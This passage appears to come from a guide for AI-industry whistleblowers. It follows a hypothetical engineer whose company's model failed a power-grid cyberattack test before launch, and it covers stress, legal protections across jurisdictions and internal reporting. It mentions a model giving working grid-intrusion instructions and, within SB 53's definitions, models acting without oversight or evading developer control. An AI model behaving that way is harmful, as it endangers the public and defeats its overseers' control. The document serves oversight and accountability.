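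Distress could also lead people to neglect anonymity. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that only four of their 30 well-known whistleblowers sought it. They think the best explanations are that anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, and that many in the sample were too distressed to decide well. The second explanation is their "general impression" of the cases. They did not measure distress or check whether calmer whistleblowers sought anonymity more often. They cite Kesselheim and colleagues' 13 out of 26 in support, but that figure is only evidence that whistleblowers suffer from stress, not that stress changed their decisions.

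Other explanations are at least as plausible. Beri and Baker note that some people may go public deliberately, because retaliation is easier to spot when everyone knows who reported. Others may have had little anonymity left to protect. In the pharmaceutical cases, the court kept the complaints sealed, but some whistleblowers had already complained inside the company and were obvious suspects. Ines gave up some anonymity when she wrote to the launch owner. The chance of a quick answer probably justified that, but she should be aware of the loss.

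Stress can also keep people silent. In *Acute stress amplifies experienced and anticipated regret in counterfactual decision-making*, 30 participants went through a stressful task and 30 through a harmless one. The stressed group felt worse on learning what they would have won by choosing differently, and they made more choices that protected them from regret. Ines could regret either speaking or keeping quiet. But the meeting where the safety team explains her mistake is much easier for her to picture than a blackout in some other city, so fear of regret may well keep her quiet.

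Which emotion Ines feels may matter as much as how stressed she is. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review, found two studies that linked anger to greater willingness to report and one that linked anxiety about the wrongdoing to greater willingness, while people who felt hopeless were less willing. In *Examining Whistleblowing Intention*, a survey of telecom employees in Pakistan, those who expected more retaliation were more inclined to stay silent. This research measures what people say they would do, and they often act less bravely than they say. If the findings hold for real decisions, Ines might act too quickly when she is furious with the launch owner and too slowly when she decides that nothing will change.

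### Safeguards

Advisers commonly recommend some mixture of setting conditions in writing, pausing, consulting a trusted adviser and keeping a factual log. Nobody seems to have tested any of these on people deciding whether to report wrongdoing. Van der Velden and colleagues noted that there were no randomised trials of any measure to protect whistleblowers or help them recover. The advice is therefore based on common sense, with some indirect support from the experiments.

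McDonald's study of nurses is the closest thing to a test. Most of the nurses who had reported tried to cope by tackling the problem, and they rated four such methods as effective. Most of those who had stayed silent tried to manage their feelings instead, and rated every method they used as ineffective. This is weak evidence for giving Ines something practical to do, because people who have taken a difficult step may want to believe that it helped.

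Writing down conditions for acting guards against both haste and paralysis. While she is calm, Ines could write that she will contact the safety team if the launch owner has not replied within three working days, drop the matter if somebody shows her a valid second test that the model passed, and send nothing outside the company before she has spoken to a lawyer. She should also list every route open to her, including the ones she dislikes, because stressed people tend to stop looking before they have considered all their options.

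Her conditions can go out of date. If she learns that the model has broken into a real power company's network, for example, she should change the plan rather than wait three days. A useful rule is that she can freely make changes that lead her to ask another question internally, but should first discuss with someone else any change that would make an irreversible step easier.

The evidence for a fixed pause before irreversible steps is somewhat better, at least for its minimum length. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Stress Drains Decision-Making Over Time* reports an experiment in which the effects of stress on decisions grew over the first hour after a stressful event. An hour's walk after a bad meeting might therefore end when the effects are strongest. Waiting until the next day should outlast the immediate reaction, and waiting two nights would be safer if the first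 is sleepless, but no experiment has established the right length. A pause also won't undo the effects of months of conflict.

The pause also has to start early enough. If Ines begins a two-day pause on the eve of the launch, she will decide either in a rush or too late, and Doroc and colleagues' results suggest that stress and hurry are a particularly bad combination. She shouldn't pause before reversible steps. If she believes somebody is in immediate danger, she can tell the safety team tonight and still wait before she publishes anything.

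A trusted adviser can notice options that Ines has missed and ask why she suddenly feels certain. One person interviewed by Kesselheim and colleagues recommended finding a minister or "a shrink who's confidentiality-protected", and others stressed the need for an experienced lawyer. A lawyer can tell Ines what she may disclose and to whom, and a therapist can help her sleep and think without seeing the log. A friend outside the industry can do some of this too, if Ines describes how she feels and leaves out the test result. Beri and Baker propose that a future AI whistleblower office include an advice body, partly because of the stress they saw in their cases.

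Ines should choose the therapist herself. Van der Velden and colleagues cite earlier research in which between 10% and 42% of whistleblowers, depending on the study, had been referred to a psychiatrist as a reprisal. Her employer may be sincere in offering counselling, but before she accepts, she should ask what the counsellor would report back to the employer.

*How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide for people in conflict with AI companies, also recommends licensed therapists over informal coaches, because therapists have a legal duty of confidentiality, and it urges readers to keep seeing their friends. This advice is sensible, but the guide, whose author describes being under threat at the time, also recommends spreading encrypted copies of sensitive information among contacts so that it can't disappear. If Ines did this, she would be giving company secrets to people she could not control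 before a lawyer had told her whether she was allowed to. Someone who has been through a similar conflict can give valuable advice, but the conflict may also have distorted that advice.

A dated log of facts makes up for some of the effects of stress on memory. Ines might write that on Monday she asked the launch owner whether anyone had repeated the test, and that by Thursday she had received no reply. She should leave out guesses about motives or label them as guesses. If she rereads the log after a week and finds that she has become much more certain without any new facts, her fear has probably grown faster than her evidence. The log may also help her show retaliation, which is often subtle. Some of the pharmaceutical whistleblowers said their companies changed their duties so that they could no longer meet their sales targets, which gave the companies a pretext to dismiss them.

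The log has to stay within company rules. Writing down in a private notebook when she asked a question is much less risky than writing down the model's instructions for attacking a power grid. Copying test results to a personal phone could give her employer a legitimate reason to discipline her, even if she is right about the danger. She can note where a document is kept without copying it, and ask a lawyer before she takes anything home.

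## What the law protects, by who receives the report

Before Ines makes a formal report, she needs to know which recipients the law covers. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing certain workers for giving certain kinds of information to certain recipients. If the law doesn't cover Ines, her information or the recipient, her employer may be free to dismiss her even if she is right about the model.

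The table lists the main rules as of December 2026 for people who work for private companies. New York has its own row because its law covers more than California's.

| Law | Inside the company | To a public authority | To the press or public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any employee who suspects a broken law; covered employees who see a catastrophic risk | The same, with a shorter list of authorities for catastrophic risk | No specific protection |
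| New York | A suspected broken law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | The same, usually after trying to tell the employer | No specific protection |
| US federal | Mainly fraud at listed companies and dangers in particular industries | Suspected securities violations reported to the securities regulator, and some industry-specific reports | No general protection for private-sector staff |
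| EU | Suspected breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | The same, with no need to report internally first | Only if earlier reports failed, the danger is pressing, or an authority is unsafe or unlikely to help |
| UK | Suspected crimes, broken legal duties and dangers to anyone's health or safety | The same, if the authority officially handles that subject | Only if the worker passes several further tests |

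### California

Most companies that build the most advanced models have their headquarters in California. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who tell a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate about anything they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal. Reasonable cause means that a sensible person with the same knowledge could hold the belief, even if it proves wrong. The section applies whether or not reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so the duty-speech argument is weak under it.

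Section 1102.5 does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 gives AI companies new legal duties, and any employee can report a company that breaks them. It also lets some employees report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law.

The new duties apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Breaking any of these duties violates state law, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. An engineer with no safety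 role can therefore report a violation under section 1102.5.

Suppose the framework of Ines's company promises to hold back any model that fails the power-grid test. She could tell the state's attorney general that the company plans to break this promise. But the section protects information that discloses a violation, and her employer could argue that none has occurred yet because the launch is still thirty days away. Her case would be stronger if the framework also required the company to act immediately, such as by telling the board about a failed test, and the company had not done so.

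Her message to the launch owner may not count as a protected disclosure. She asked whether anyone had repeated the test but did not mention a broken law, so a court could treat the message as ordinary work conversation.

#### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee can also report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

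- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acts without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law sets a threshold for the size of the harm but no minimum probability. A 2% chance of an incident that kills 1,000 people might qualify, if a court considered 2% a material risk, but a near-certainty of 40 deaths would not. LawAI adds that the single-incident rule could exclude harm spread across separate incidents. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused ten deaths in each of 100 unrelated incidents, 1,000 people would die, but no single incident would reach the threshold.

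Ines's concern doesn't fit this definition well. An attack on a power grid could easily cause more than $1 billion in damage, but the model she is worried about instructs a human beginner rather than attacking the grid itself, and a grid attack is not one of the listed weapons. LawAI reads the law as excluding any cyberattack that a person directs, however large. If that is right, even the head of the safety team could not rely on the catastrophic-risk provision to report this danger. The provision would fit much better if the model had broken into a grid on its own during the test.

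SB 53 does not require harm to have occurred before it protects a report about a catastrophic risk. The text of section 1107.1 on FindLaw covers activities that "pose" a danger. A table in Winshell's article in the San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates the law's limits when it describes SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft, told Winshell that an employee would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but her objection still has some force, because an employee has to guess how a court would judge an estimate of deaths that nobody can calculate reliably.

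#### Who can report it

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some thefts of model weights, the numbers that make a model work. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition of a covered employee as including anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only part of the safety team. Ines's lawyer could argue that preparing models for release involves managing risk, and the company could reply that this is the safety team's job.

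Tom almost certainly falls outside the definition because he is a contractor. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that he is an employee. Tom works for a testing firm, so that argument would hardly help him. Ganz and Koch say in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that legislators removed protection for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute. A developer can therefore use a nondisclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from warning the developer's own board, even though evaluators often have the clearest view of a model's failures.

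#### Good faith and reasonable cause

SB 53 sets a lower standard for making an internal report than for being protected from retaliation afterwards. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Good faith requires only an honest belief, but to be protected from retaliation, an employee must also have reasonable cause for that belief.

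A safety engineer who misreads a failure rate of 0.9% as 90% and reports it through the anonymous channel has used the channel properly. But if the company identifies and demotes him, he may have no claim under section 1107.1, because a sensible engineer would have read the figure correctly. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

#### What happens after retaliation

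A covered employee who sues has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. California also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report under section 1102.5, unless the employer can show a legitimate reason. Ganz and Koch recommend that other laws copy this presumption.

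The employee can ask the court for a temporary order while the case is pending. The judge has to consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force even if the company appeals. If Ines qualified, an order that kept her employed could protect her visa, which money awarded several years later could not do.

The state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. LawAI thinks a lawsuit could be a better deterrent, and this seems right. Based on self-reported pay figures for Anthropic, an engineer's lost equity for one year would be roughly 25 to 32 times the maximum fine.

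#### The argument for a narrow law

Supporters of the narrower law were mainly worried about trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told Winshell that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could hire a competitor's employee to obtain the competitor's secrets. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help other people reproduce it.

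These are good reasons to limit who can receive a report, but weaker reasons to limit who can make one, because an engineer who writes to the attorney general in confidence gives nothing to a competitor. LawAI's guide suggests that legislators could protect a wide group of workers but require them to use a secure government office. A better argument for limiting who can make a report is that safety staff understand the risks and will send fewer mistaken reports, which could matter a great deal to an office with only one or two AI experts. That argument is less persuasive when applied to Tom, who ran the test himself.

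Some amendments weakened the bill and others strengthened it. The draft that LawAI's guide describes covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but it required a risk to more than 100 people, which the final law lowered to more than 50. The draft also banned company rules and policies that prevented reporting, and the final law explicitly covers contracts as well.

Much of the published criticism of SB 53 comes from Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger protection, so articles that agree are not always independent of each other. But Ganz and Koch's main points are easy to check against the text of the law.

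### New York and Illinois

New York law would protect Ines better. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers people who reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. The section doesn't list specific AI risks or set a minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that a serious danger to a single person can be enough.

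New York law could therefore plausibly protect a worker who reported the failed power-grid test, whether a human or the model carried out the attack. The law also covers some independent contractors, which might help Tom if he worked for himself. The worker generally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public authority, with exceptions for serious emergencies.

New York passed an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it relies on this existing protection instead of copying the narrower protection in California's SB 53. OpenAI and a political group backed by technology investors had lobbied for a law closer to SB 53.

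*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes New York as the exception among US states. LawAI's guide describes a similar rule in Illinois, which covers employees who believe in good faith that they are disclosing a substantial and specific danger. These laws make it harder to argue that a general danger standard is unworkable, since employers in two large states already operate under one. But they protect people who work in those states, and Ines cannot choose New York law because it suits her better.

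### US federal law

No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railway safety and food. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of substantial and specific dangers, but only for government employees. State courts sometimes help workers whom no statute covers by ruling that their dismissal violated public policy, though LawAI's guide warns that even a lawyer may find it hard to predict when.

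#### Misleading investors

Federal securities law could apply if an AI company told investors that it would never release a model that failed a dangerous-capability test, and then prepared to release one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report suspected securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from retaliation by their employer. An employee who wins a retaliation claim under the act can recover double back pay.

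Dodd-Frank protects an employee who reports internally only if they have also reported to the SEC before the employer retaliates. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC anything. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation did not cover him, because the law defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC.

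If Ines suspected that her company had misled investors, she could make the same mistake by reporting internally first. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports of securities fraud, but it mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities, and employees have only 180 days after retaliation to file a complaint. Neither law would help her if her only concern were that the model was dangerous.

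SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. A company breaks the rule by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact. Some OpenAI employees relied on the rule when they complained to the SEC about the company's nondisclosure agreements. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, the SEC has brought fewer cases under the rule during the current administration. The rule is still in force. The firm warns companies that a later administration could bring fraud cases over present conduct, but those cases may come too late for an employee who needs help now.

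#### Trade secrets

An employee who is protected from dismissal may still be sued over trade secrets. Test results, model weights and safety methods can all be trade secrets if they are valuable because the company keeps them confidential. An employee who wrongfully discloses them can face a civil claim or, in some cases, criminal charges.

Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added in 2016, gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a trade secret solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They must make the disclosure in confidence, either to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney. Because the immunity covers only trade-secret claims, it does not excuse breaking into a system to obtain a document.

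If Ines reasonably suspects that the launch will violate SB 53, she can show the log to a lawyer in confidence to investigate the suspected violation. If she thinks the launch would be lawful but dangerous, the immunity does not clearly apply. SB 53 could protect a covered employee from dismissal for reporting a lawful catastrophic risk, but the employee could still lack clear immunity for disclosing the secrets in the report. Ines could argue that a lawsuit against her was retaliation, but she would rather not have to test that argument.

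The immunity also covers reports to American officials but not to foreign ones. The EU AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and Ganz and Koch suggest that US employees might turn to it if they cannot find expert officials at home. The wording of the federal immunity would not cover an engineer in California who sent confidential test results there.

#### Bills in Congress

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that would cover Ines much more clearly. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect people who report violations of law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Ines would not have to show that more than 50 people might die or that the model would act alone.

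Under the bill, workers could take a concern to Congress, the Justice Department or their own manager. Remedies for retaliation would include reinstatement and double back pay, according to BillTrack50's summary of the House version. A worker who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor or go directly to a federal court. Companies could not use a contract to make workers give up these rights or force them into private arbitration.

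The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the committee responsible for it. By 5 June 2026, more than a year after the bill's introduction, that committee had taken no recorded action, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Later that month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment also covers contractors.

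Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another version. It is unclear whether the final bill will include the whistleblower amendment. Ines should treat the protections as a proposal unless a lawyer shows her that they have become law.

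AIWI wants Congress to go further and set fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum would be $5 million, or 500 times California's. The proposal would also explicitly protect equity and cover everyone who has access to an AI system under a written agreement, which would probably include Tom.

Three other bills would create a federal regulator for advanced AI, but they don't necessarily protect whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, came from a longer draft that included whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary on the bill, found that the introduced version dropped all of those protections. An employee could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel, but nothing in the bill would stop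 the company from firing that employee. The bill was still with House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The other two bills are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. It isn't clear whether any of the three now protects whistleblowers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none would override stronger state laws. That change is important for employees in California, because the July version of FRONTIER would have displaced parts of SB 53. None of the three is law as of early December 2026.

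### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive protects reports about breaches of particular EU laws. The AI Act extends this protection to breaches of its own rules from 2 August 2026. Some of these rules are relevant to Ines's case because they require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include a model helping people carry out cyberattacks.

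Suppose Ines worked in Dublin. To be protected, she would need reasonable grounds to believe, when she reported, that her information was true and concerned a breach the directive covers. The directive includes reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to occur, so she would not have to wait for the launch. She could go to a public authority without trying an internal channel first. Her employer would have to prove that any later punishment had another justification, and it could not take away her rights by contract.

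The directive protects contractors such as Tom, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work because of their connection to the person reporting. SB 53 does not protect relatives. LawAI considers this a serious gap in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

Each EU country implements the directive through its own law, and the details vary. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so a Dublin lawyer should check whether the duty Ines had in mind already applied.

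#### When the directive protects going public

The directive protects a person who goes to the press or the public after reporting to an authority, with or without an internal report first, if nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed. Ines could not wait the three to six months that an authority is allowed, because the launch was thirty days away.

She could go public sooner if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach might pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The directive's examples are an emergency and a risk of irreversible damage. She could also do so if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or had little prospect of working, for instance because officials were colluding with the company or someone might destroy the evidence.

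If a company planned to release a model for download after it had failed a reliable test, and added no safeguards, that might count as a risk of irreversible damage. But Ines has only a log entry and an unanswered message. Based on assumed figures, she estimates about an even chance that the company is dealing with the problem. A court might ask why she had not phoned the safety team before contacting a newspaper.

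Even if she met one of these conditions, she could not safely publish everything she had. The directive protects people from liability for disclosing information only if they have reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. Readers would need to know that the model had failed a test and that the company planned to release it anyway, but they would not need the instructions for attacking a power grid.

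If Ines works in California, she gains little from any of this. She could send a report to the EU AI Office if the company planned to sell the model in Europe, but an EU directive probably wouldn't stop a Californian employer from dismissing her under a Californian contract.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers a wider range of concerns, including information that a worker reasonably believes tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether the problem has happened or is likely to. The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. If Ines had worked in London, the danger of even one death in a blackout could have qualified.

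The conditions for protection become stricter the further a report goes from the employer. If Ines told her employer, she would need only these reasonable beliefs. If she told one of the authorities on the government's official list, she would also have to reasonably believe that the matter fell within its responsibilities and that her information was substantially true. An unchecked anonymous rumour might be enough for an internal warning but not for a report to a regulator.

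Disclosure to a newspaper usually has to pass several more tests. Ines would need to believe reasonably that her information was substantially true, and she could not be acting for personal gain. She would also need one of these reasons for not relying on the normal channels:

- she reasonably expected retaliation if she told her employer or a listed authority;
- there was no listed authority for the subject, and she reasonably expected her employer to hide or destroy the evidence;
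- she had already told her employer or a listed authority essentially the same thing.

Finally, going to the press would have to be reasonable in all the circumstances. For an exceptionally serious problem, the law does not require one of the three reasons, but the other tests still apply. A tribunal has to consider who received the information. Telling one experienced reporter that the company had ignored a failed test would be easier to defend than posting the whole log online.

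The Act also voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. It covers some agency workers and contractors as well as employees, so whether it covered Tom would depend on who controlled the terms of his work. He would have a better chance of protection than in California.

### Why the press has the least protection in the United States

The main American laws for private-sector staff specify who can receive a protected report, and they do not include journalists. SB 53 lists the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Section 1102.5 lists more public bodies. LawAI notes that California does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. The First Amendment does not protect staff from retaliation by private employers, because it restricts only the government.

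An employee who goes to the press also loses the trade-secret immunity, which requires a confidential disclosure to an official or a lawyer. If the employee has signed a nondisclosure agreement, the company may sue for breach of contract. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against whistleblowers, but LawAI's guide notes that uncertainty about what a court will do can be enough to keep people quiet. Departing employees may also risk their equity, as OpenAI's former exit agreements showed.

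The federal Whistleblower Protection Act can protect government employees who speak to reporters. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015 in the case of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a journalist about a plan to cut security on flights. AI companies are private employers, so their staff cannot rely on that law. Ganz and Koch write that legal protection for public disclosure is "unprecedented in the US", so they don't recommend that legislators include it. MacLean's case shows that this description is slightly too strong.

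Legislators have some reason to treat the press differently, since nobody can undo publication. The European and British conditions reflect this but still allow public disclosure in some cases. American law gives private-sector employees much less protection when the official channels fail, which is when they are most likely to consider going to the press.

It can also be unclear which officials a protected report can go to. LawAI warns that SB 53's phrase "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, so Ines could not be sure that a private letter to one senator would have the same protection as a report to the attorney general. Section 1102.5 more clearly protects testimony to a public body conducting an inquiry.

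### Why legal advice should come before the first report

A lawyer can help Ines choose the recipients, wording and order of her reports before she sends anything, but can only defend her choices afterwards. She can lose protection under Dodd-Frank if she reports internally before going to the SEC. In New York, she can face a different problem if she goes to an authority without first trying to tell her employer. A US Justice Department pilot programme can pay people for information about corporate crime, but Debevoise notes that it pays only for misconduct the government doesn't already know about. If the company reports itself first, a later whistleblower may get nothing.

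Ines should speak to her own lawyer, because the company's lawyers may be honest and helpful but their duty is to the company. AIWI keeps a list of lawyers who take AI whistleblowing cases without charge. In the first conversation she can describe her job, where she works and the type of concern without handing over the log. The lawyer can then decide whether the trade-secret immunity applies and which documents are necessary.

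She needs legal advice before she sends a message that she may later have to rely on as a protected disclosure, though she didn't need it to ask the launch owner a normal work question. With thirty days left, she should try to arrange the call this week. She should tell the safety team about an immediate danger without waiting for the appointment.

The lawyer would probably begin by comparing the failed test with the company's published framework. If the framework requires a delay after such a failure, Ines could write to her manager that the log records a failed test and that she believes the planned launch would break the framework and SB 53. That message would give her a much better claim to protection than "I'm worried about this model". If the framework doesn't require a delay, she couldn't honestly write that, and the lawyer would have to look for another duty the company may have broken.

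## Reporting inside the company

Suppose Ines's lawyer finds that the company's framework requires it to hold back any model that fails the power-grid test. Ines now has something specific to report, with 25 days left before the launch, and has to choose whom to tell inside the company. OpenAI has published more about its internal reporting process than other leading AI companies, so its rules are a useful guide even though Ines works elsewhere.

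### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

OpenAI expects staff to raise most safety concerns during their work, for example while preparing a launch. They can also go to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time, without exhausting normal discussion first. The Integrity Line is a 24-hour anonymous service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024.

Compliance manages the Integrity Line, so concerns raised through either route reach the same team. The team reviews each concern with subject experts. It may conclude that suitable people are already making the decision, or it may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (a staff committee) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

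OpenAI wants the review to establish whether "the right decision makers" have enough information, not whether their decision is correct. If Ines worked at OpenAI and its executives had approved the launch knowing about the failed test, Compliance could close her case without anyone repeating the test. If they had only seen a summary that left the test out, the review could work very well, because Compliance would get them the missing result.

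OpenAI handles reports of misconduct more formally than safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within 2 business days, checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team. If the report makes a credible allegation of a legal or policy violation, an investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved. The person who made the report gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. OpenAI states that its safety reviews are not formal investigations, and it sets no deadlines for them. It promises only to tell the person who raised the concern when the review has finished. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises OpenAI for introducing the 2-day and 30-day deadlines, but they appear only in the policy's section on misconduct.

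Some concerns fit both categories. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its safety framework as a safety concern, but it counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Ines couldn't know whether anyone at her company intended to break the framework. But OpenAI also counts any violation of AI safety law as misconduct, intentional or not. Under rules like these, she could write that the launch would break SB 53 and ask Compliance to treat her report as both. Compliance might refuse, but if it agreed, she would get deadlines and possibly an investigator.

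The Integrity Line lets Compliance ask an anonymous reporter questions, and OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would reveal the reporter's identity. The details in a report can still identify its author. If Ines mentioned that the launch owner had not answered her question, he would know she wrote it. Even if she mentioned only the log, the company could narrow the author down to fifteen people.

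### The internal channel SB 53 requires

SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires the company to give a covered employee who reports through the anonymous channel monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

The quarterly rule makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a report, but it is too slow for Ines. Her first monthly update could arrive after the launch. If she filed her report just after the directors received their quarterly summary, they might not see it for three months, which would be about nine weeks after the model went on sale. She would have to ask for a faster answer herself.

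AIWI found no explicit commitment in OpenAI's policy to monthly updates, quarterly reports or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, and the law requires the updates and reports whether or not the policy mentions them. OpenAI goes further than SB 53 by not restricting its anonymous line to covered employees, so an engineer like Ines could use it without first proving that managing risk was part of her job.

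### Other companies' policies

AIWI has campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. By late January 2026, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety framework. AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published theirs.

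Four companies also described their policies in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The table combines their answers with what was public in January 2026. Meta and Microsoft do not appear in the survey.

| Company | Published by January 2026 | Covers dangers that break no law | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Yes | Yes, with technical protection |
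| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Yes | Yes, with technical protection |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | Yes | Yes, with technical protection |
| xAI | No whistleblowing policy | No | Yes, but no specific technical protection |
| Meta | General code of conduct | No answer | No answer |
| Microsoft | General code of conduct | No answer | No answer |

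Google DeepMind told the institute that its policy was public and pointed to Google's code of conduct, but said it also had several internal policies. That explains why AIWI counted the policy as unpublished. xAI said that its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations, so an engineer there who reported a danger that broke neither might not have been covered. SB 53 took effect after the survey, and xAI may have changed its policy since.

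All four companies said that the people who handle whistleblower reports could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without asking for approval. Outsiders can't check this, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's current policy, under which a safety concern does not lead to a formal investigation. The policy on a company's internal network may be newer and more detailed than anything public, so employees should read it before relying on these answers.

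### Writing a report that someone can act on

A manager can do more with a report that contains a specific claim, the evidence for it, a requested action and a date. Ines might write:

> The launch log records that the model gave a beginner working instructions for breaking into power-grid control systems. I have found no repeat test. Our framework requires us to hold back a model that fails this test, so I believe launching it would violate the framework and SB 53. Please ask the safety team to repeat the test with the planned safeguards switched on, and send me the result by Friday. If the model fails again, please ask the safety committee to decide on the launch date.

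A manager could answer "I'm worried that leadership is ignoring safety" by saying that leadership takes safety seriously. Ines's question about a repeat test is harder to brush off because it has a yes-or-no answer. She has also left out her guess that nobody is dealing with the problem, so the manager can help without first defending anyone's motives. If the safety team has already repeated the test, he can answer her by sending a link.

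The Friday deadline leaves the committee about three weeks to meet before the launch. If she set no deadline and her company followed OpenAI's 30-day standard for misconduct, she might hear back five days after the launch.

The message should go to someone who can order the test. AIWI advises insiders to consider whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the problem, and whether the report fits their commercial interests. In Ines's case, the executives want to launch on time, but they would also want to know if customers could soon use their model to attack a power grid. AIWI also suggests looking at how the company has treated people who raised concerns before.

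### Recognising a report that has failed

If the safety team tells Ines on Friday that it will repeat the test next Tuesday, the process is working, even though she has to wait for an answer. If her manager replies only that "the right people are aware", she has nothing to check. She can ask once more who will decide and whether they will do so before the launch. If nobody will tell her, or the decision is due after the launch, her report has probably failed, even if everyone has been polite.

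Another bad sign is a reply that answers a different question. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is accurate, they explained the schedule but did not address the monitoring problem.

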